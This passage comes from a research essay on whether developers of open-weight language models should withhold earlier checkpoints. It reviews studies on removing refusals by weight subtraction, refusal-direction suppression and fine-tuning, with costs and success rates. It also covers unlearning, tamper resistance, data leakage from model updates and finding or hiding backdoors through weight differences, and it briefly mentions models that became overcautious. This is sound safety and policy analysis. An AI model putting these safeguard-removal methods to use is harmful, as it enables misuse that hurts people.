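The overlap is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. If safety had its own region of the weights, safety training and harmful training should both change that region, and their overlap should be the highest, but it never was. The greatest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training with the base-to-assistant difference, and between mathematics training and safety training with the narrower difference.

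Squaring the cosines makes a direction and its opposite count as the same. The experiment therefore shows which directions a kind of training moves the weights along, but not whether it moves them forwards or backwards.

In the last experiment, the team compared the models' activations on thousands of mathematics questions and two sets of harmful or toxic prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for mathematics. Other researchers have found a refusal direction, a single pattern in the activations that largely determines whether a model refuses. The two results are compatible because one distinctive direction would barely affect a comparison across many directions.

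Ponkshe and colleagues call safety entangled with general learning because of these results. Their experiments are evidence that subtraction can't remove safety alone, but subtracting the whole difference still removes the safety training, so the entanglement doesn't protect the final model. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) found that a public base model and its aligned version can be enough to reverse the alignment without any training. Many developers already publish both, so intermediate checkpoints are not the only source of this risk.

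### Can anyone locate safety in the weights?

Other evidence on entanglement points in both directions. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding the weights responsible for safety. They reasoned that if a model has such a region, a method should find roughly the same one whichever harmful questions it starts from. They ran the methods on ten sets of questions and calculated

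overlap = (weights in all ten regions) ÷ (weights in at least one region)

Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce one of the methods. For most of the rest, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The overlap fell when they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, for example from 0.29 to 0.18 in one Llama 2 assistant. They suggest that either there is no well-defined safety region or current methods can't find it.

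Agreement among ten regions at once is a strict test, though. The 0.29 figure is for regions that each contained the top 1% of weights, and ten random selections of that size would have almost nothing in common. The methods therefore seem to be finding a recurring region, but its boundaries are unclear and much of it is also useful for harmless tasks.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a much clearer separation by searching for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers but not to do ordinary tasks. These made up at most about one in every 100,000 of the model's weights. Setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled the model's refusals. Most other abilities held up. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the models became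 overcautious.

The separation was much clearer in assistants than in their base models. Orgad and colleagues tracked it across the published checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model and saw it emerge gradually during post-training, especially after preference training. They can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training. However, a Mistral assistant trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training did not show the separation once its refusals were disabled.

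This is good news for defence, because it suggests that a developer could weaken a model's ability to produce harmful answers as well as teach it to decline. Refusals may not be equally easy to isolate, though. The result also conflicts less directly with Ponkshe and colleagues than it first appears to. They studied the largest patterns of change across a whole model, and could easily have missed a change that depends on one weight in 100,000.

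The Olmo result is relevant to which checkpoints a developer releases. If post-training makes part of a model's harmful behaviour more separate from the rest, the base model is a poor starting point for finding what safety training changed, and a later checkpoint would be better.

### A narrower difference might be cleaner

The narrowest useful difference is A − P, which leaves out most of what a model learns about being an assistant. It is unclear how much A − P contains besides safety, and the available evidence is indirect.

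The closest thing to a direct test used a toy model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) invented a small artificial language in which each input combined an operation with material to perform it on. They marked certain combinations as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but dangerous with "bomb". They first trained the model to carry out instructions, then trained it to give a blank response to unsafe combinations, and examined how its weights differed before and after this safety training.

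The difference had a marked effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. The researchers also moved the weights gradually from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, and then beyond it. The model's handling of unsafe inputs changed along the way, while its behaviour on safe inputs stayed essentially the same. Moving from the later checkpoint back to the earlier one is the same as subtracting the safety difference, so in this toy model, subtraction would have removed the refusals and left the other skills intact.

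The difference in weights is unlikely to be as clean for a real assistant. The toy model had only one way to refuse and a fixed rule for when to do it, whereas real safety training covers tone, partial answers and judgement about ambiguous requests. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama models, but they had to use the wide difference between the base model and the assistant, so their results can't show how clean a narrower difference, closer to safety training alone, would be.

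They also found that successful jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, barely triggered the change safety training had made. The toy model processed them as if they were safe. A change with so little effect on ordinary inputs is easier to evade, and presumably easier to remove without much damage to the model.

Full-sized models provide better evidence about whether the starting checkpoint matters. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied twelve models of between 1.8 and 70 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the weights after supervised fine-tuning from the weights after preference training, then moved the final model's weights further in the same direction. All twelve improved on a test of how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. The largest model's score, corrected for the judge's bias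 towards long answers, rose from 21.2% to 25.7%.

When Zheng and colleagues tried the same thing with the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, the answers got worse. They think this is because the earlier training wasn't aimed at human preferences, so going further in that direction didn't bring the answers closer to them. The difference in weights across one stage of training can thus reflect that stage's purpose much more reliably than a difference that covers more of the training.

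Even the narrow differences included unwanted changes. When the researchers pushed models they had trained themselves further along the difference, answers sometimes became much longer but no better, because the preferred answers in the training data tended to be longer. The study also measured preference rather than safety, and it moved models further in the direction of training rather than back towards the earlier checkpoint. It couldn't include Llama, Gemma or Qwen, because their developers had published the final assistants without the checkpoints from before preference training.

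Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested safety more directly in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. One of their two pairs of models consisted of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model (P) and a version with additional safety training on about 15,000 examples (A). They copied some of A's weights into P, which is equivalent to adding part of the difference A − P to P.

The team tested the result on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, chosen because the safer version refused them and the original answered them. After the copying, the original refused 19, 17 and 27 of them. It also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, chosen because the safer version wrongly refused them and the original did not. Copying a difference that came entirely from safety training therefore transferred that training's mistakes as well as its benefits. In a second pair, where the difference also included instruction training,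 refusals transferred less consistently and none of five harmless prompts caused a refusal.

Zong and colleagues copied the weights over in stages, in six series of tests. In five, copying more of the safer model's weights sometimes made the hybrid refuse less. If parts of the difference between the models interact like this, it will be hard to predict what happens when someone subtracts only some of it. But the sets of prompts were small, and the researchers added safety to a model instead of removing it.

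### No direct test on a large model

A search found no study that measures how subtracting only the weight changes from safety training affects both the refusals and the abilities of a current large model. The search wasn't exhaustive, and developers may have run such tests privately. Outsiders would struggle to run them without a checkpoint from immediately before safety training.

The result would matter less for the model in question than one might expect, because a developer who publishes P mainly gives away P itself. If A − P contained only the effects of safety training, subtracting it from A would just give back P, which anyone could already download. If A − P also contains other changes, subtracting part of it, or more than the full difference, will probably damage the model in ways that are hard to foresee.

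One exception is a model that learns important skills after its safety training. P would lack those skills, so someone might try to remove the safety training while keeping the later skills. This would be most plausible if the developer had published checkpoints from right before and right after safety training, because the difference between them would not include the later skills. None of the studies above tested this.

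A published safety difference might also work against other models, though it is more likely to work against those from the same base, including the developer's own later versions, than against a competitor's unrelated model. *Chat Vector* and *CantoneseLLM v2* successfully added weight differences to models that had changed a good deal since the base model but still descended from it. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the difference between two assistants built on different base models, the resulting model collapsed.

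## Would withholding earlier checkpoints protect the final model?

The main argument against withholding earlier checkpoints is that it protects very little if people can already stop the published model from refusing. Subtracting weights requires an earlier checkpoint, but other ways of removing safeguards require only the final model.

Removing safeguards from open-weight models is common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Other users had repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, in compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. The total is approximate because an AI model sorted the listings and some may contain the same weights.

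### One direction in the activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In every model, they found a single direction (a particular pattern of rises and falls across the activations) that largely determined whether the model refused.

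Suppressing this refusal direction made the models answer many of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that the information could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals and doesn't just accompany them.

The same change can be written permanently into the weights, which makes it easy to share. Arditi and colleagues altered models this way and tested them on 159 harmful requests. The table gives the proportion of requests that produced a harmful answer. "Standing instructions" are text that a developer has the model read before every conversation.

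| Model | Original | Altered, with standing instructions | Altered, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the explicit safety rules in Llama 2's standing instructions, the altered models still gave few harmful answers. But anyone running an open-weight model can leave those instructions out, so the last column is a better guide to how the models would behave when misused.

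The alteration did little measurable damage. In the largest model from each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, and some rose. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that this test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models tend to refuse. Altering a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing.

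The important detail for the release decision is that the team used only the published chat model, with no base model, intermediate checkpoint or examples of harmful answers. They defended publishing their method by arguing that it didn't substantially change the risk of open models, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) support the earlier evidence on fine-tuning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, they conclude that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful material have consistently been enough to undo even the best safety training, and that defences can at best make this "sufficiently onerous".

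### Refusal is more complicated than that

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of refusals in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each. Their eleven sets of requests included harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, tasks the model couldn't do, questions that treated the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

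Each set had its own direction. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 for similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and a few scored close to 0. Yet strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, whichever direction was strengthened. The style of the refusal depended on the direction. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, and others produced moral judgements or legal disclaimers. Joad and colleagues traced this to a small core of internal features that all the refusals share, plus many specialised ones that shape the wording.

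Their results on removing refusals are harder to interpret. In one test, suppressing the direction for safety refusals eliminated most of those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. In a second test, which pooled different kinds of request, suppressing a single direction mostly had much less effect, and in the Gemma model it never removed more than about 14% of refusals. Suppressing what the eleven kinds had in common removed 81% of refusals in the Gemma model, 70% in the Llama model and 87% in the Qwen model.

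This changes the explanation more than the policy conclusion. Although the mechanism is more complicated, disabling its shared core was enough to remove refusals in these models, and the researchers found that core using only the finished assistants. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, where the mechanism may have more backups. The largest models Arditi and colleagues tested were about that size, but they are now several generations old. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, provides some evidence from a much larger model. It reports that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights.

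### Safety training that starts in pretraining

All of these models learned to refuse mainly in post-training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety measures built into pretraining are harder to remove. "Abliteration" means suppressing a model's refusals without retraining it.

They used six published versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion weights. The versions differed in which safety measures their developers had applied to the training data:

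- keeping only text that an automatic classifier rated as safe
- rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material
- tagging text as harmful or safe
- adding conversations in which the model refuses

The researchers put 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests to each version, suppressed its refusals, and asked again. The pattern for harmful requests was as follows:

| Safety measures in pretraining | Refusals after suppression |
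|---|---|
| None | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text and rewriting | Fell a lot, from the highest starting point |
| Safe text, rewriting and tags | Stayed high |
| Safe text, rewriting and refusals | Fell less |
| All four | Barely changed |

The third row shows that the usual measure of safety, a model's refusal rate before anyone alters it, can be misleading. That version initially refused more harmful requests than the others, so a developer comparing refusal rates would have picked it as the safest. But an alteration that took little effort removed many of those refusals.

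Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining measures spreads safety more widely through a model, so suppressing one pattern removes less of it. They also call training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, but the evidence for this is less direct because none of the six versions had refusals as its only safety measure. Among ordinary assistants, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 refused less often after the alteration, but Qwen3 refused as often as before, so the same alteration may not work on every conventionally trained model.

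The study was small, and it counted refusals without checking whether the answers were useful. A model of this size could provide little information that would help anyone do serious harm. The combined recipe may not work as well in a large model, or against fine-tuning, which the researchers didn't try.

Still, publishing a base model that already has such safeguards does less to undermine the final model's protection. The comparison was also possible only because the developers had released the partly protected versions along with the finished one. If they had released only the final model, outsiders could have learned that it resisted this alteration, but not which safeguards were responsible.

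### What happened when OpenAI withheld a base model

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight reasoning models, known as gpt-oss, without their base models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access.

Within two weeks, an outside researcher had turned the smaller model, which has 21 billion weights, into something resembling a base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base model* (2025) describes the work of Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta. Over four days, Morris trained the released model a little further, assuming that most of what it had learned in pretraining was still there.

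The altered model continued ordinary text instead of reasoning step by step and answering as an assistant. It also gave instructions the original refused to give, including how to build a weapon. In a short test, it reproduced passages word for word from three of the six books Morris tried. Those passages are the best evidence that Morris recovered something from OpenAI's pretraining, since a model would be unlikely to memorise particular books during brief extra training on general web text.

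Morris told critics that the project had "recovered the base model's distribution with some error", meaning that the altered model would produce similar text to the base model, with similar probabilities. He did not recover the original weights, or claim to. Some effects of the post-training also remained. When given a prompt laid out as a conversation, the model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot, and it could still work through reasoning problems, though less well.

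Someone who wants answers to harmful questions has little reason to care whether the weights are the original ones, but a researcher studying what post-training changed needs the originals. If A is the released model, B the base model that OpenAI kept private, and M Morris's version, the researcher wants A − B. The only difference available is A − M, which shows Morris's changes in reverse, not OpenAI's. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how close M is to B. In this case, withholding the base model hindered researchers more than it hindered people trying to get past the refusals.

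This kind of recovery can't bring back what a model never learned. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous fine-tuning could make gpt-oss, reports that the company had filtered the pretraining data, especially for hazardous biology. But Casper and colleagues describe that filtering as ineffective, so it may not have protected much.

### What withholding could still do

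Someone who wants a capable model without safeguards will presumably take the easiest route. Let R be the cost of removing the safeguards from the final model, including the expertise it takes and any damage it does as well as the computing. Let U be the cost of making an earlier checkpoint equally useful. If the developer publishes that checkpoint, the cost drops from R to whichever of the two is lower. The protection from withholding it is therefore

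R − min(R, U) = max(0, R − U)

Withholding a base model may add no protection, because training it to follow instructions can easily take more work than removing the final model's safety training. The last checkpoint before safety training can already follow instructions and has little or no training to refuse, so someone who had it might need almost no further work to make it comply with harmful requests. If it were withheld, they would have to remove the final model's safety training instead. The argument that withholding is futile is therefore much stronger for base models than for this checkpoint, where it depends on the safety training being easy to remove.

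Removing safeguards clearly takes little computing for many models, but it also takes skill and motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do it, while warning about highly motivated malicious actors. If developers withhold the earlier checkpoints, everyone except those actors still faces that obstacle.

Once one person removes the safeguards and posts the result, R for everyone else is the effort of downloading a file. 10a Labs found that repackaged copies stay available even after a site takes down the original, and *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of release. Withholding P may therefore cause only a short delay for a popular model. The delay could last longer for a model that few people bother to alter, or one that is difficult to alter well.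 The cost of running a very large model isn't a reason to withhold P, since P is the same size as the final model and costs as much to run.

Quality is a better reason to withhold P. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, removing refusals from the largest models may not work and can make them perform worse. The experiments with negation in the previous section also often reduced the models' abilities. P would come from the developer without this damage. Arditi and colleagues measured only small losses, but their tests consisted mostly of short questions. A model could do well on those and still become less reliable over the hundreds of steps in a real cyberattack. The researchers also considered each of their measures of quality flawed in some way.

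But the earlier checkpoint lacks any skills the model learned after safety training. If a long stage of reinforcement learning came later, a slightly damaged final model could easily be more capable than the earlier checkpoint. The case for withholding the checkpoint is strongest when safety training comes last and the checkpoint has almost all of the final model's abilities.

None of this matters for requests that the final model already answers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated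 attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For cyberattacks, R was effectively zero, so withholding an earlier checkpoint of Kimi K3 would have protected almost nothing.

Safety training seems to prevent more misuse on other subjects, so there is more to protect. The pilot study in *Guardrails Under Test* asked 27 models for help with terrorism, one request at a time and without trying to trick them. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of the answers began with a warning or refusal but then gave the content anyway. Two of the models had already lost their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The gap between these two and the rest suggests that safety training still prevents a good deal of casual misuse. But the gap was easy to narrow, since claiming to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose raised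 compliance across the models from 17% to 42%.

The argument that withholding is futile also depends on final models staying easy to alter. So far, newer models have not become consistently harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models. After attempts to remove refusals, the newer release retained between 26 percentage points less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. Deleting dangerous abilities, so that there is little left to recover, isn't yet a reliable alternative either. None of the methods in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) resisted recovery while meeting the paper's other requirements.

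If one of these defences does start to work, R will rise, and an earlier checkpoint will become correspondingly more valuable to an attacker. Suppose a developer removes knowledge of dangerous biology from a finished model so thoroughly that someone would have to teach it the subject again. A checkpoint from before the unlearning would still have all of that knowledge, even if it had already been through safety training. If it refused questions about biology, an attacker could strip out the refusals in the usual way and get the knowledge for perhaps a few dollars, instead of paying to retrain the model.

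Filtering the pretraining data from the start avoids this problem because no checkpoint ever has the knowledge. A developer who expects to rely on unlearning has to think about earlier checkpoints before the method exists, because nobody can recall published weights. A checkpoint that adds little risk today would still be available after the developer had released a better-protected version of the same model.

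## When does an earlier checkpoint add real risk?

An earlier checkpoint adds risk when it offers something that would be harder to get from the final model. The absence of ordinary refusals often doesn't qualify, because people can suppress refusals in the final model without an earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints are more worrying when they still contain knowledge the developer later removed, lack tampering protection the developer later added, or already work as capable assistants but haven't learned to refuse. People can also compare two checkpoints to learn what the developer changed between them, and that change might work on other models.

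### Knowledge the developer removed

A checkpoint from before unlearning still has the removed knowledge, but how much this matters depends on how completely unlearning removed it from the final model. Most current methods don't remove it completely. They adjust a trained model's weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that such models tend to recover the removed content after fine-tuning on harmless data, and Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored dangerous knowledge that other researchers had removed from a model. An attacker may also be able to find out which subjects were removed. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), Au, Kurmanji and colleagues identified those subjects with 100% accuracy, using only the models' answers and the training data that the unlearning had left in place. In cases like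 these, an earlier checkpoint would save an attacker some effort, but the attacker could recover the knowledge without it.

Exact unlearning is more thorough, because the developer retrains the model without the unwanted data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented patient records in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. Given a few identifying details from a record, the model trained on the records reproduced the rest exactly 14% of the time, and the retrained model never did. In this case, nearly all the risk comes from the earlier version. But exact unlearning is practical only for data that enters late in training, because removing something the model learned in pretraining would require repeating most of pretraining.

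### Knowledge the model never had

If a developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the data before pretraining starts, that knowledge is missing from every checkpoint. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

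The strict filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final phase. A looser version sent the suspicious documents from the final phase to a small AI classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. For example, always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. They showed no apparent decline in general knowledge or common sense.

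The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think this would stop a determined attacker, because someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can easily run several thousand more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The harmless material they used, together with its tests, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material may be much harder to put together.

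Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up some of what it never learned. Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent behaviour that needs no precise knowledge, such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. A filtered model therefore still needs safety training, and a checkpoint from before that training might agree to help with anything it does know about.

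O'Brien and colleagues studied small models without instruction training, and their questions measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They also published their unfiltered model, which gives researchers a valuable comparison. They could justify this because the model was weaker than open models already available, but a leading developer couldn't say the same about an unfiltered copy of its best model.

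### Protection against tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive later changes to the weights. For example, a developer might simulate attempts to remove the safeguard and train the model so that those attempts have less effect. A checkpoint from before this training has much the same abilities without the protection, so an attacker would prefer to start from it.

A checkpoint saved before the developer applied its strongest safeguard can add real risk, even if it has already been through ordinary safety training. To decide which checkpoints are sensitive, a developer therefore has to look at when it applied that safeguard, which may be much later than when it applied its first.

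How much risk an earlier checkpoint adds depends on how well the protection works, and so far it hasn't worked very well. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose these methods often say they resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the best resisted only around several hundred fine-tuning steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one step can use many examples, but the gap is a good reason to distrust a developer's own tests. Methods that resist for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

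O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly made it ineffective. Circuit breaking did complement filtering by stopping models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But no combination of defenses held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. If a developer used both methods, a checkpoint from before the circuit breaking would lack only the weaker protection.

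Suppose removing the safeguards takes 300 steps of fine-tuning on the protected model and 30 on the earlier checkpoint. These numbers are invented but within the range that outside tests suggest. Withholding the checkpoint would then add 270 steps to an attacker's work. This is a very small obstacle, since Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But if the protected model could withstand a million steps, publishing the checkpoint would let attackers avoid almost all of them.

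Leading developers don't seem to rely on such methods yet. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open language models released in 2025, one from each developer. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what malicious fine-tuning could achieve. Some developers may have done more than they documented. Still, this looks like a risk to plan for, and withholding checkpoints seems to do little to prevent it today.

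### A capable assistant that hasn't learned to refuse

A helpful-only checkpoint is the simplest case because people can use it as downloaded, without subtraction, fine-tuning or comparison with another version. A raw base model also lacks refusals, but it is much less convenient because it may lose track of a long task or imitate a bad answer from the web. Skilled users can work around some of these problems, and they can use public examples to train the model to follow instructions. But few people have the expertise and computing power to do that well, and a cruder attempt would produce a worse assistant.

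Instead of using an earlier checkpoint, someone could strip the refusals from the final model, which is often cheap but may leave traces of the safety training. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that had become less safe after extra training in reasoning. In two of them, changing only the text that accompanied a request cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 29% to 1%, although scores in school mathematics fell by 11 points. The researchers conclude that the reasoning training had masked the safety training without removing it. A deliberately stripped model might likewise become cautious again partway through a task. A true helpful-only checkpoint has no safety training that could resurface. Nobody has shown that this difference would matter much in practice, so it adds only modest concern.

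The argument that a helpful-only checkpoint is more useful than a base model is strong, but it rests mostly on how developers train these models. There is little direct measurement of how much each would help someone do harm. The difference also varies by model. A small helpful-only model, for example, may know too little to be dangerous.

### What a correction gives away

Releasing a corrected model raises a problem similar to one software companies have long faced. When a company fixes a security hole, attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to work out what the hole was, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

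Models differ from software in ways that limit the comparison. A program's instructions have definite meanings, so a small change can point straight to a flaw, whereas retraining a model can change billions of unlabelled numbers, most of them slightly. An attacker who wants the uncorrected model can also run the old copy instead of looking for someone who forgot to update. Knowing the flaw would mainly help them attack other people's systems, such as a customer service tool that still runs the old version. Unlike most software patches, a correction to a model can also expose text the developer added to the training data or removed from it.

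Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, showed this with the small models of the time. They compared the probabilities that two versions gave to the same words. For a phrase with tokens t₁ to tₙ, they calculated

score = Σ [p_new(tᵢ) − p_old(tᵢ)]

where p_new(tᵢ) and p_old(tᵢ) are the probabilities that the updated and original versions give to token tᵢ, after the tokens before it. A phrase with a high score has become much more likely, which suggests that it was in the new data.

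In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it after adding 940 messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. When they compared the two models' predictions for phrases starting with "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. That phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the updated model didn't find it among the top 10,000 results.

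The same method also works when a developer deletes data. Suppose someone asks a company to remove their messages, and the company releases a retrained model. Comparing it with the earlier version can single out those messages, so complying with the request may expose the person more than ignoring it would have.

Wu and colleagues found that this problem persists in newer models. They gave each model the first part of a text that exact unlearning had removed, and counted how often they could recover the rest word for word:

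| Removed text | Model | Earlier version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 5.0% | 7.5% |

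Using the retrained version alone never recovered more than 1.3%. Comparing the versions sometimes more than doubled the rate, but in the Llama model most of the leak came from the earlier version alone. The comparison added less when the earlier version had memorised the text more thoroughly. Mixing unrelated data into the retraining reduced the leak only slightly, and random noise prevented it only in amounts that badly damaged the model.

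These experiments measured memorised text in models that the researchers had trained on small datasets to make them remember some of it. They are strong evidence of a privacy risk, but much weaker evidence about whether a comparison could recover a dangerous skill, which depends on more than reproducing a passage.

### How much the weights reveal about training

Even when a model hasn't memorised its training text, two checkpoints can help someone find a substitute for it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public documents for ones that would push the earlier model towards the later one. In simplified form, the score for a document x is

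score(x) = u(x) · D

where u(x) is the small change in weights that training on x would cause, and D is the weight difference. The score is high when the two changes point in the same direction. Because the highest-scoring documents tend to resemble one another, the researchers chose a set whose combined effect pointed along D.

They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to sort news stories by subject. A new model trained on 1,000 documents chosen this way, all from Wikipedia, sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The method worked less well for sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, where it reached 60%, compared with 40% for random documents and 88% for the real data.

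The documents the method chose were not the secret training data, and by the researchers' measures they were only slightly more similar to it than random documents. The method recovers some of the data's usefulness, which could still matter to a developer who wants to keep its training recipe private. Nobody has shown that the method works for the full post-training of a commercial assistant.

That is a large gap, because narrow training is much easier to detect than broad training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking. An AI agent that could see how the training had changed a model's activations identified its general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the model before and after training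 did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Ordinary chat-assistant training left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training, their agents could no longer reliably identify its purpose.

Minder and colleagues also compared some of the narrowly trained models with the original base model instead of the assistant each was trained from. The agent did about equally well, despite the other training in between. So if a developer has already published the base model, withholding the intermediate checkpoint may not hide a narrow change made later.

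The same leaks also help auditors, who want to know what a developer or supplier changed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had an AI model read a one-page summary of the weight difference between a small base model and fine-tuned versions of it. The AI model flagged 40 of 47 versions with a hidden rule that sent web requests to the wrong address, and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 harmless versions. It found none of the 48 backdoors added through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on six example tasks found 46 of the first 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 added through adapters.

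Output comparisons are easier to fool in other circumstances. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the best weight-based method ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. It kept working when the researchers trained models to behave normally on ordinary text, which hid the backdoors from methods based on outputs or activations. But other tricks hid backdoors from the weight-based methods, and no method they tried resisted both kinds of evasion. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a more ambitious method that answers plain-language questions about what changed, but that work focused on simple differences.

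When a developer corrects a released model, it usually can't withhold the old checkpoint, because that checkpoint is already public. It can still choose whether to publish the corrected weights, but withholding them would leave users with the flawed version. The risk from an earlier checkpoint is easier to avoid before the first release, when the developer can remove private data or fix a flaw and publish only the corrected model.

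### Using the difference on another model

Someone might also try to subtract the weight changes made by one model's safety training from a related model. The two models would need the same architecture and size, but many models meet that condition because people build on the same few base models. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, as of July 2025 Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and more than 1,000 of a similar-sized Qwen model.

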